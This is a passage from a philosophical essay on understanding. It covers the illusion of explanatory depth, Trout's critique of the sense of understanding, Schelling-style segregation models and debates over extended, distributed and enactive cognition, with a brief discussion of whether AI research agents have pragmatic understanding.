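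None of this shows that the agents are aware in the sense of having experiences, or that they deserve praise, and people gave them their tasks. If pragmatic understanding requires moral responsibility, Stuart's conclusion may well still hold. But we have already seen reasons to doubt that requirement, such as the case of the radiologist who gains her abilities overnight and reads X-ray images as well as anyone.

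Stuart warns that if we drop responsibility and require only abilities, we will have to credit calculators, telescopes and particle colliders with understanding, since their abilities far exceed ours. This doesn't follow if we keep the rest of the definition. A telescope has no pragmatic understanding of the stars, because it doesn't learn and can't change its approach when something goes wrong. A research agent can do both to some extent, so it could have a limited pragmatic understanding of training runs.

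How limited it is depends on how robust the agent's abilities are. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how much its researchers use agents, not how well the agents cope when conditions change. Success at ordinary tasks wouldn't establish robustness either, because if most training runs fail in a few familiar ways, an agent could do well by matching each failure to one it has met before, as LOOK-UP would. To find out whether the agent has anything more like a skill, researchers could cause new kinds of failure and see whether it still finds the fault.

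## Telling understanding from the feeling of understanding

An AI agent that matched each new failure to an old one might appear to understand training runs, and people can similarly overestimate their own understanding. Most adults have seen thousands of bicycles and would say they know roughly how one works. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested this by asking people to pick out the picture with the chain in the right place. In one wrong picture, the chain ran round the pedals and the front wheel, which would make steering very hard. In another, it didn't reach either wheel, so pedalling would do nothing. More than a quarter of the participants chose wrongly in one study, and 43 percent did in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

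This is awkward for any account on which familiarity with a thing gives people understanding of it. It also shows why we need to separate feeling that we understand something, understanding it, and giving others evidence that we do. A student may feel sure that she understands pendulums and be wrong, or she may understand them without any particular feeling. She may also give her teacher evidence that she understands them, by correctly predicting what a shorter string would do, when her prediction was a lucky guess. Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling is itself evidence of understanding.

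### Zips, can openers and air pumps

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap between felt and actual understanding in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
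4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowledge of the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

After each of the last three steps, participants rated their original understanding again. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the ratings fell sharply each time and that many participants were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

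They also tested other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. The drop was much smaller for facts and plots, and procedures showed no drop. That is encouraging for accounts of understanding as skill, since people seem to judge fairly well whether they know how to do something. But someone can know a recipe and still cook badly, and these ratings didn't measure how well anyone cooked.

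Keil suggested several causes. People rarely have to explain how things work, so they get little practice at noticing when they can't. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Someone who learns that brake pads slow a car may feel that she understands brakes, even though she doesn't know what makes the pads move. And people may mistake what they could work out by looking at an object for what they already know. This last cause matters for physical models. The chemistry students lost much of their advantage without their molecular models, and a student who had never worked without one might not have expected that.

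Later experiments have found the illusion repeatedly. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three studies with a total of 607 participants. Why the ratings fall is less clear. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing can also lower people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated. So participants may just be becoming more modest in general, rather than discovering a particular gap in what they know about zips.

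Another possibility is that participants at first answer a different question from the one the researchers mean to ask. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not to hear about radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this with 83 students. They asked some how well they understood a list of devices in general, as Rozenblit and Keil had done, and others how well they understood the physical mechanism. Everyone then explained a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Asking about the mechanism reduced the illusion by 0.60 standard deviations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that it eliminated the illusion for the pump but not for the zip.

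If this is right, part of the illusion comes from confusing two kinds of understanding. A person who rates her understanding of zips highly may be right that she can use one, fix a snagged one and tell when one is about to break. She is wrong if she takes this pragmatic understanding for an ability to explain how the teeth lock. Her feeling of understanding would then be a fairly good guide to her skill but a bad guide to whether she has an explanation.

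### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling is no guide to truth. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists and laypeople tend to accept an explanation, and to stop looking for another, when it gives them a sense of understanding.
2. This sense is a kind of confidence, and two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight, produce much of it.
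3. These biases affect people whether or not the explanation is true.
4. So the sense of understanding isn't by itself a reason to think an explanation is correct.

As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites a 1977 experiment in which people named the more frequent causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99 percent of the time, but they were right only 73 percent of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Physicists have also shown overconfidence about physics.

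Hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Three to six months after the trip, 84 percent showed hindsight bias, typically by remembering higher probabilities than they had actually given to things they now believed had happened. Anyone who explains an event is open to the same bias, because she already knows how it turned out.

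Trout adds examples of false explanations that felt satisfying. The Roman physician Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile, and Ptolemy saw no point in looking for further causes of falling once it was clear to him that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe. Such examples show that the feeling of understanding can accompany a false theory, but not how often it does. The feeling can also accompany a correct theory, as in Trout's example of Darwin, who found natural selection a very satisfying explanation.

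The feeling of understanding isn't necessary for understanding either. In experiments on speech, people identified words faster and more accurately when they had already heard the same speaker say them, even though they didn't know they had learned anything about the speaker's voice. Trout calls this sensitivity a form of understanding.

Ylikoski accepts much of Trout's conclusion but thinks Trout uses the wrong kind of evidence. Trout cites no experiments on explanation, and some psychologists have disputed whether people are overconfident in general. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are better evidence, because they compare explanations directly with other kinds of knowledge.

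Trout's argument threatens accounts that identify understanding with the feeling of understanding much more than it threatens de Regt's. Both philosophers discuss a person who knows Bernoulli's principle but doesn't understand why planes fly. Trout says that, in one sense of "understand", this person lacks a certain feeling, whereas de Regt says the person lacks a skill, which someone else can check. De Regt took Trout to be dismissing understanding altogether, but in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* Trout rejects this as a fundamental misinterpretation.

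### Are scientists any better?

Ylikoski doubts that scientists are less likely than other people to overestimate their own understanding, even though they explain things for a living. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague. The participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, but scientists working on new problems have no expert to ask. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they aren't competent to judge, and those colleagues have reasons to exaggerate it.

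These suggestions are plausible, but Ylikoski admits that they are speculative and that there was little relevant research on scientists. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further and hold that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is from 1693, when the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three results was most likely: at least one six from 6 dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.62 and 0.60.

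Newton also offered an explanation without the calculation. It amounted to dividing the dice into groups of six and saying that the first player needs a six from only one group, while the others need one from every group. But a player with 12 dice can also win by throwing two sixes in one group and none in the other. The explanation also doesn't depend on how likely a six is, so it should work equally well for loaded dice, but it fails if each die lands on six a quarter of the time. The chance of at least one six from 6 dice is then 0.82, and the chance of at least two from 12 is 0.84.

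Newton could do the calculation for any dice, so his mathematical skill was not at fault. But he wrongly thought he could also explain in a few words why the answer was correct. He had no reason to notice this mistake while his predictions about fair dice were right, but he would have had one if someone had asked him about loaded dice.

Shiffrin and colleagues think precise mathematical models and simulations strengthen the illusion of understanding, because a model that predicts well seems to explain well too. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that formal models are also a good way to expose the illusion, as is preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data. Both can be right, because writing down a model forces scientists to commit to definite assumptions, but the model's success can make them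 forget how many of those assumptions they have never tested.

### Simulations that are easy to play with

Jaakko Kuorikoski thinks this danger is particularly serious for simulations. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* (2009), he argues that people who assess what simulations contribute to understanding often confuse the feeling of understanding with understanding itself, and should use explicit criteria instead. *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, develops the point with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities.

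Schelling's city is a checkerboard with two kinds of counters and some empty squares. A counter stays put unless fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, in which case it moves to a random empty square. Each move changes two neighbourhoods and may leave a former neighbour with too few of its own kind, so that counter moves as well, and so on. The board often ends up highly segregated, even though the rule lets a counter stay where up to two-thirds of its neighbours are of the other kind.

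Someone who plays with a computer version of this model will soon be able to predict what happens if the counters become less tolerant or the board becomes more crowded. But the basic model leaves out differences in income, where the jobs are, and discrimination by lenders and estate agents. To predict what would happen in Chicago if lenders stopped discriminating, the player would need to know things that practice with the counters can't teach. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that people can mistake their skill with a model for an understanding of its target, especially when that skill comes with a feeling of understanding. They don't dismiss the model, which shows that intolerance isn't needed to produce segregation. This result survives many changes to the model's assumptions.

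The user may not understand the simulation either. Scientists often run ready-made software or modify someone else's program, so they can get results quickly without knowing all its assumptions or where it stops being reliable, especially when the model is opaque.

Vivid images may add to the problem. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that moving pictures are one of several things that could make people overestimate what they have learned from a video. But vivid images can also help people notice real patterns, as a better display did for the engineers working with the dish of neurons. Whether an image misleads people depends on whether they check what they think they have seen.

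Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose a way to measure how much a tool improves understanding and how much it creates an illusion of understanding. Researchers can compare how many what-if questions people answer correctly with and without the tool, and check whether it gives them more false beliefs about their own abilities. This would work for AI assistants too. After reading a chatbot's explanation, people could rate their understanding and then answer new questions without the chatbot. If their ratings rose more than their scores, the explanation would have widened the gap between how well they think they understand and how well they actually do.

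### A useful signal

The feeling of understanding can be useful even though it is fallible. Ylikoski, following Keil, describes it as a signal that people know enough to act and can stop looking for information. People need such a signal because nobody has time to understand everything completely. The pleasure of satisfying curiosity is also a strong motive for doing research.

Two contributors to a volume that de Regt and colleagues edited in 2009 defend the feeling more strongly. Peter Lipton thinks it can guide scientists towards good explanations, though he denies that the feeling is itself understanding. Stephen Grimm calls it conditionally reliable. People tend to feel that they understand something when it fits their other beliefs, so the feeling is a reasonable guide if those beliefs are accurate. Ptolemy's feeling of understanding misled him because his beliefs about the Earth were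 inaccurate.

Trout accepts that the feeling of understanding may track the truth when people have a good theory, but he doubts that it then adds anything, because their success comes from the theory. This seems too harsh. A physicist with an accurate theory still has to decide which of her ideas to work on first, and the feeling could help her choose. But she can't use it to judge whether her theory is accurate, because she would feel much the same if it weren't.

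The feeling of understanding should be most reliable where people quickly find out when they are wrong. Trout notes that rigorous feedback removed overconfidence in at least one experiment, but says that scientists rarely get anything like it. That is true of someone who explains a mass extinction, but less true of someone who builds lasers, because a badly built laser doesn't work. So people's confidence in their practical skills may be more reliable than their confidence in their explanations, which would also fit Rozenblit and Keil's finding about procedures.

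### Tests for skill and tests for acquaintance

For Ylikoski, people understand something when they can draw correct conclusions about it, including about what would happen if things were different. They can show this by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. A mechanic who can repair more kinds of fault understands engines better, other things being equal. Geologists can't intervene in the past, so they have to rely on prediction and explanation.

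Someone can pass any one of these tests without much understanding, as LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, showed for prediction. It is much harder to pass all of them on new cases by luck or memory. The tests suit accounts of understanding as skill because they test the skill those accounts describe, but they don't support those accounts over intellectualism. Ylikoski himself says that understanding consists of knowledge about what depends on what, and isn't a special skill. He also requires scientists to be able to state their understanding, which the pitcher Phil Niekro probably couldn't have done.

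Acquaintance is harder to test. On Russell's strict definition, a person who sees a colour knows it completely, so there is no error for a test to detect. If people can also be acquainted with bicycles and cities, we can at least check whether they have encountered them. An ecologist's field notes, for example, may show that she spent ten winters among lynx. But an encounter doesn't guarantee understanding. Lawson's participants had seen plenty of bicycles, and many still made mistakes about how they work.

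A defender of acquaintance could say that the people who picked the wrong picture of a bicycle had never really attended to the chain. That may well be true, but we know it only because they picked the wrong picture. We could also find out by asking them to draw a bicycle, put a loose chain back on, or spot a badly drawn bicycle, but these all test abilities too. Even to check that the shopper is acquainted with a shade of white, we would have to see whether she can match it while she looks at it. Hommen's appeal to practical success relies on a test of ability in the same way.

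Using abilities to test for acquaintance doesn't show that acquaintance is just an ability. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever itself, though doctors also have other evidence of fever. Suppose two ecologists could answer the same questions, recognize the same signs and manage the same animals equally well, and one of them said that her years in the field had given her a deeper understanding of lynx. She might be right, but neither she nor her colleagues could distinguish that understanding from a strong feeling of familiarity.

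## Situated cognition and the location of understanding

How well people do on a test of understanding depends partly on what they are allowed to use. An ecologist might answer dozens of questions about hares and lynx with the Lotka–Volterra equations in front of her, but only a handful without them. If understanding is an ability, we have to decide which result measures it. We also have to decide whether the understanding belongs to her alone or partly to the paper she writes on.

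Theorists of situated cognition agree that thinking depends on the body, tools and surroundings as well as the brain, but disagree about whether the tools are part of the thinking.

### Four views of long multiplication

Few people can multiply 567 by 843 in their heads, but most can do it with pen and paper. They multiply 567 by 3, by 40 and by 800, write down 1,701, 22,680 and 453,600, and add these to get 477,981. Each step needs only simple arithmetic such as 3 × 7, and the paper keeps the results until the end. Toon's *Where is the understanding?* draws on neural network research for the idea that brains are good at recognizing patterns but bad at long chains of reasoning. Paper lets people replace one hard task with many easy ones.

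On the traditional view in cognitive science, all the calculating takes place among symbols in the brain. The situated views give the paper a larger role:

- **Embedded.** The thinking happens in the head. It depends very heavily on the paper, but the paper is only an aid.
- **Extended.** While someone is using the paper, it is part of the thinking, just as her nerve cells are.
- **Distributed.** The person and the paper form one system, and researchers should study how information moves through it. Whether they draw the boundary around a brain, a person or a whole team with its instruments depends on what they want to explain.
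- **Enactive.** Thinking is something living creatures do by acting on their surroundings. Multiplying consists in the writing, looking and carrying. It doesn't start in the brain and then spread to the paper.

Edwin Hutchins, who developed the distributed view, describes it as a way of looking at the world and not a claim about what the world is like, so it is compatible with the embedded view. The enactive view is more radical. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) compare perceiving with driving, which depends on an engine inside the car but doesn't happen inside the car. They also deny that basic forms of thinking involve mental representations, which are inner states that present the world, rightly or wrongly, as being a certain way. They can allow that multiplying with written numerals involves such representations, because it isn't a basic form of thinking.

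### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the extended view in a 1998 paper. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. They conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that part of his mind is therefore outside his head.

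This doesn't apply to everything Otto could look up. The notebook has to be reliably at hand and easy to consult, and he has to trust it automatically. Wilson and Clark, in *How to Situate Cognition*, admit that probably no real notebook meets these conditions. They think temporary cases are much more common, such as long multiplication, in which a person and some paper form a thinking system for a few minutes.

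Robert Rupert opposes the extended view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) and prefers the embedded one. He argues that notebook entries work so differently from memories that we should treat them as different kinds of thing. He also worries that the extended view would deprive psychologists of their subject matter. They want to know how a child, Sally, develops between the ages of two and six, but the view would give them just as much reason to study Sally together with a ball she bounced one afternoon.

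Wilson and Clark reply that the differences are what make tools worth using. Paper helps because it keeps figures that a brain would lose. That is true, but the embedded view explains it equally well. Rupert's worry about psychology isn't decisive either, since researchers can study both Sally and what she can do with a book.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that connecting something to a thinker doesn't make it part of the thinking. Wilson and Clark agree, but say that the right kind of connection does. A hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, would contribute nothing to a person's thinking if it lost all contact with the rest of the brain, but one in a distant vat would contribute as usual if it exchanged the usual signals. This shows that being inside the skull isn't what matters, but it doesn't show that anyone is connected to a sheet of paper closely enough for the paper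 to be part of their thinking.

Hutto and colleagues argue that research suffers when psychologists draw the boundary of cognition too narrowly. They cite Anthony Chemero's survey of 116 papers on how animals explore objects. Most of the papers described the objects too vaguely for anyone to repeat the research, although animals explore an object differently if they can climb it. But someone who holds the embedded view would also want the objects described properly, so the survey doesn't show whether surroundings are part of thinking or only affect it.

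### Barbara's sketches

Toon applies the extended view to understanding. He imagines Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, at an airport with Tom, who asks why planes experience Dutch roll, a weaving, rocking motion that turbulence can set off. A gust turns the nose to the left, so the right wing moves faster through the air and gains lift, and the plane rolls to the left. The tail fin then swings the nose back, but the nose overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side.

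Barbara remembers the principles and the relevant facts about the plane, but to connect them she has to write down simplified equations, sketch a tilted plane, add arrows to show which way it will move, and sketch where it will be a moment later. Without paper, she might not be able to say how a change in one quantity would affect the others. Toon thinks we would still say without hesitation that she understands Dutch roll. She grasps how the facts fit together partly by marking and inspecting the paper, so Toon concludes that her understanding isn't entirely in her head.

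If Tom asks about a plane with swept-back wings, Barbara can work out what would be different. Someone following the procedure by rote could not, so she is doing more than that. A person can also memorize a procedure and carry it out without any paper, and still not understand it.

Toon argues that we can't assume the sketches only communicate to Tom what Barbara has already worked out, any more than we can assume that people multiply in their heads and use the paper as a record. In Barbara's case the assumption would be false, because by hypothesis she couldn't have worked it out without the sketches. Toon admits that Barbara is invented, and that finding out how closely real scientists resemble her would take empirical research.

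Tom is a harder case. Suppose he has the web address of an online course in aeronautics. He can reach all the relevant information, and given time he might work through it, but he doesn't yet understand Dutch roll. Toon excludes him by applying the conditions for Otto's notebook. The information isn't easily accessible to Tom, he doesn't trust it automatically, and he would answer slowly and hesitantly. Toon is right to exclude Tom, but for the wrong reason. If Tom had an expert on the telephone all day, trusted her completely and repeated her answers at once, he would meet all these conditions, but only the expert would understand Dutch roll. Barbara, unlike Tom, can decide what to draw next and see what follows from it.

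A referee suggested a further objection to Toon. Perhaps Barbara has a standing disposition to grasp Dutch roll and needs paper only to exercise it, just as she needs oxygen. Toon responds that this assumes she eventually copies the sketches into her head. But the objector doesn't need that assumption. Barbara presumably still understands Dutch roll when she is swimming and has nothing to write on. Toon accepts a similar point about lift, that she understands it even when she isn't thinking about it. So her understanding can't consist only of what she does on paper. It seems to include an ability she keeps while swimming, to work things out once she has paper again.

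Toon concedes that the embedded view can accept the case. On that view, Barbara's understanding is a mixture of thinking and something that isn't thinking. Toon still suggests that the case may favour the extended view, because people disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook but agree that Barbara understands. However, they agree that Barbara herself understands, and hardly anyone would say that Barbara and her paper understand, so ordinary usage doesn't favour the extended view here either.

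### Eight coins

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski identify understanding with the ability to answer what-if questions correctly. They hold that when a scientist needs a model to answer such questions, the understanding belongs to the scientist and the model together.

A row of coins shows how a model can do part of the cognitive work. The example simplifies Schelling's segregation model by having coins swap places instead of moving to empty squares. Someone lays out eight coins, alternating heads (H) and tails (T). A coin's neighbours are the coins up to two places away on either side, and a coin is content if at least half of its neighbours match it. If a head and a tail are both discontented, they swap places.

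| Stage | Row | Discontented coins |
|---|---|---|
| Start | H T H T H T H T | 2nd and 7th |
| After one swap | H H H T H T T T | 4th and 5th |
| After two swaps | H H H H T T T T | None |

At the start, the second coin is a tail whose neighbours are two heads and a tail, so it matches only one of the three. The seventh coin is in the same situation with heads and tails reversed. The other six coins are content. After the second and seventh swap, the fourth and fifth each match only one of their four neighbours instead of two, so they swap as well. The row is now completely segregated, although every coin would have been content with an even mixture.

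Most people could foresee the first swap, but fewer would foresee that it would upset two coins in the middle. The player doesn't have to, because she can make the swap, look along the row and apply the rule again. The positions of the coins record the consequences for her. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard moving the counters as part of the inference. They add that it is not a coincidence that movable counters suit creatures with eyes and hands.

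She can now answer further questions. If matching a third of its neighbours were enough, no coin would move. No coin would move if she bent the row into a ring either, because each would then have exactly two matches among its four neighbours. So the segregation in this row starts at its ends, and cities don't have ends of that kind. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that any result from a single model may depend on an assumption made for convenience. They recommend checking whether it also follows from a family of models with different assumptions.

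The philosopher Wheeler uses a jigsaw to distinguish the embedded view from the extended one. Only on the extended view are the pieces, alongside a person's nerve cells, part of what her thinking is made of. The same goes for the coins. The player and the coins plausibly draw the conclusion together, in the sense that each contributes to it. But a child could make both swaps correctly without knowing that the coins had anything to do with cities. The child and the coins would reach the same result without either understanding segregation. To understand it, the player needs to know what the row is for and how far she can trust it, and the coins don't help her with that.

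### Modelling without mental representation

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski still say that a model represents its target, but they mean only that people can use it to draw correct conclusions about the target. Rolla and Novaes, in *Ecological-Enactive Scientific Cognition*, accept most of this account but think it works better without representation.

Rolla and Novaes combine enactivism with Gibson's ecological psychology, which studies affordances. Like Knuuttila, they treat models as artifacts. A model is always made of some material, even if it's only symbols on a screen, and its makers shape it for people with human eyes and hands and the right training. For example, an orrery gets the distances badly wrong, because at the true scale the planets would be too small to see or the model would be too big to handle. A novice can still learn from it how the planets' apparent backward motion comes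 about. Rolla and Novaes call this understanding *how* the system works, and they think it is more basic than understanding *that* it works in a certain way, or why it does. They think the novice gains it by handling the model rather than by forming an accurate picture of the planets.

Rolla and Novaes also draw on the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris's material engagement theory, which holds that making and using things is itself a way of thinking, not the product of earlier thoughts. A prisoner who counts the days on her fingers, for example, soon runs out, and then also has to remember how many times she has used each finger. If she scratches a mark on the wall every day, she avoids this problem and can invent new signs for weeks and months. People in the ancient Near East may have done something similar on a much larger scale. From about 7000 BC they used clay tokens to keep track of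 food and other goods. By about 3300 BC they were pressing the tokens into hollow clay envelopes, and later they used solid tablets, on which drawn signs eventually replaced the impressions. Rolla and Novaes think that working with clay helped people form the abstract idea of a number.

On the extended view, the marks on the wall add to a capacity the prisoner's brain already had. Rolla and Novaes say instead that she and the marks together make up a new way of counting, which we can't divide into her part and the wall's part.

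The example also shows why it is hard to do without representation. If the prisoner forgets to make a mark on Tuesday, her total will be wrong because each mark stands for a day and one day has no mark, not because of any fault in the wall. Rolla and Novaes say that numerals represent quantities, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that models don't represent their targets. They could instead claim only that people can do all this without representations in their heads.

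### When the target is absent

Even the weaker claim faces an old objection, which Rolla and Novaes set out to answer. People can think about things that aren't there, such as last week's meeting, a distant planet or an unbuilt city. An animal can respond to a branch because the branch affects its senses, but an unbuilt city can't do that. The obvious explanation is that something in the head stands in for the missing thing.

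Rolla and Novaes answer that scientists usually have a model in front of them. An astronomer can't handle the planets, but she can learn to predict what they will do by handling the model. This explains a good deal while the model is in front of her, but not how she can lie in bed that night and work out what would happen if one planet moved faster. Rolla and Novaes suggest that thought experiments may be a special kind of model, or not models at all, and that they can't support thinking the way a material model does unless someone expresses them in a medium. Yet people can follow Galileo's argument about the two falling stones without looking at anything.

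In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen (2026) thinks that mental models fill this gap. A mental model is a flexible body of knowledge that a person can run through in imagination to work out what would happen. Critics of mental representation are often thinking of an older theory, on which the mind contains something like sentences whose parts refer to things in the world. Pesonen agrees that this theory has serious problems, but thinks we can replace it without giving up representation. For example, someone can use a salt shaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are. The pepper mill represents Kaunas for as long as using it this way helps people draw the conclusions they need. Likewise, a mental model represents a situation if it lets a person draw conclusions about the situation that are good enough for her purpose.

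People can acquire a mental model by handling a physical one. After a few rounds with the coins, the player may be able to see in her mind that the swaps will start near the ends. On Pesonen's account, she now has a mental model of the row, which she can use without the coins. If the row helped her think about cities, her mental model will too. The chemistry students who still did better a week after they had last used molecular models also seem to have retained something from using them. Pesonen adds evidence from research on learning that, when their goals change, people can choose actions by the results they expect instead of just repeating what worked before. This requires some stored information about how their surroundings work. Most of that research concerns simple choices, though, not the elaborate imagining that scientists do.

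Enactivists could say that the chemistry students gained new skills rather than inner models, and the experiments don't rule this out. Pesonen's definition also makes the difference quite small, because anything in a student that lets her draw good conclusions about an absent molecule would seem to count as representing it. But whether we call it a skill or a model, the student has it when there is nothing to handle, so her understanding can't consist only in handling things.

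Pesonen's account has its own difficulty with things that don't exist. A mental model is wrong when its predictions fail, but predictions about an imaginary city can never fail. To say that someone has reasoned badly about such a city, we would have to compare her conclusions with her own assumptions or with what real cities do.

### Whose skill is it?

Paper doesn't practise and has no intentions, so it can't be skilled. Even if Barbara and her paper together have an *ability* that she lacks alone, the *skill* seems to be hers. If she loses her sketches, she can start again on a fresh sheet, but Tom still can't say what swept-back wings would do even if someone gives him the finished sketches.

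The embedded view describes this most simply. Barbara has the skill, and she needs paper to exercise it, as a pianist needs a piano. Wilson and Clark emphasize what a user and a tool can do together. They describe Kanzi, a bonobo who communicates with people using a keyboard of 256 symbols, as forming a new kind of thinking device with his keyboard. They may well be right, but Kanzi is the one who learned to use the keyboard.

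A defender of the extended view could point out that people's skills are fitted to particular tools. Someone who can easily multiply 567 by 843 would struggle with DLXVII × DCCCXLIII, so we can't fully describe her skill without mentioning the numerals she uses. But we can't describe cycling without mentioning bicycles either, and we still attribute the skill only to the cyclist.

Toon recognizes that if understanding is an ability, it might be in the head after all. If understanding is just behaving in the right ways, it makes little sense to ask where it is. If it is whatever underlies that behaviour, an internalist can say that the paper is only part of the setting. Toon objects that understanding would then lack unity, because Barbara would be using one kind of mental process with diagrams and another with formulas. But Toon's own account is similarly varied, since it explains the difference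 between belief and understanding by an assortment of movements, perceptions and acts of recognition.

Rolla and Novaes also say that models help *skilled individuals*, so they still attribute skill to the person, though they would describe it as a way of dealing with things instead of something stored inside her. Pesonen too attributes the skill to the model's user.

The distributed view offers the best example of a skill that belongs to no single person. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that scientific understanding consists in what a community of scientists can work out and do. The members of a laboratory can practise together, aim at a result and get better at achieving it, even if none could do so alone. The group might therefore have a skill in the full sense, unlike a person with a sheet of paper.

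### Can acquaintance extend beyond the person?

Acquaintance is harder to extend than belief. Suppose Otto visits the museum and writes in his notebook that one of the paintings is mostly dark red. If Clark and Chalmers are right, he may still believe this after forgetting the visit. But the notebook doesn't make him directly aware of the colour, so he now knows it only by description. Toon, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, place understanding partly outside the person but leave the feeling of understanding inside. They don't discuss acquaintance, but it would be natural for them to treat direct awareness the same way.

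Colleagues can't share acquaintance either. A team may understand lynx very well because one member has studied them in the field, but the others aren't acquainted with any lynx until they meet one.

Tools can still help a person become acquainted with things, in the broader sense that covers trees and stones. Malafouris gives the example of a blind person who finds her way with a cane. Through the cane she notices kerbs and steps that she doesn't touch with her hand. Rolla and Novaes say that the cane becomes part of her experience of the world, whereas on the embedded view it only helps to produce that experience. Neither description implies that the cane is aware of anything.

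The coins don't put their user in contact with a city in the way that a cane puts its user in contact with a kerb. The person with the cane feels the difference when a kerb is higher than usual, but the coins will stay where they are if hundreds of families in Chicago move house tomorrow. Someone who has played with the coins for years may have a mental model that helps her think about Chicago, but she is no more acquainted with the city than an ecologist who knows only the equations is acquainted with lynx.
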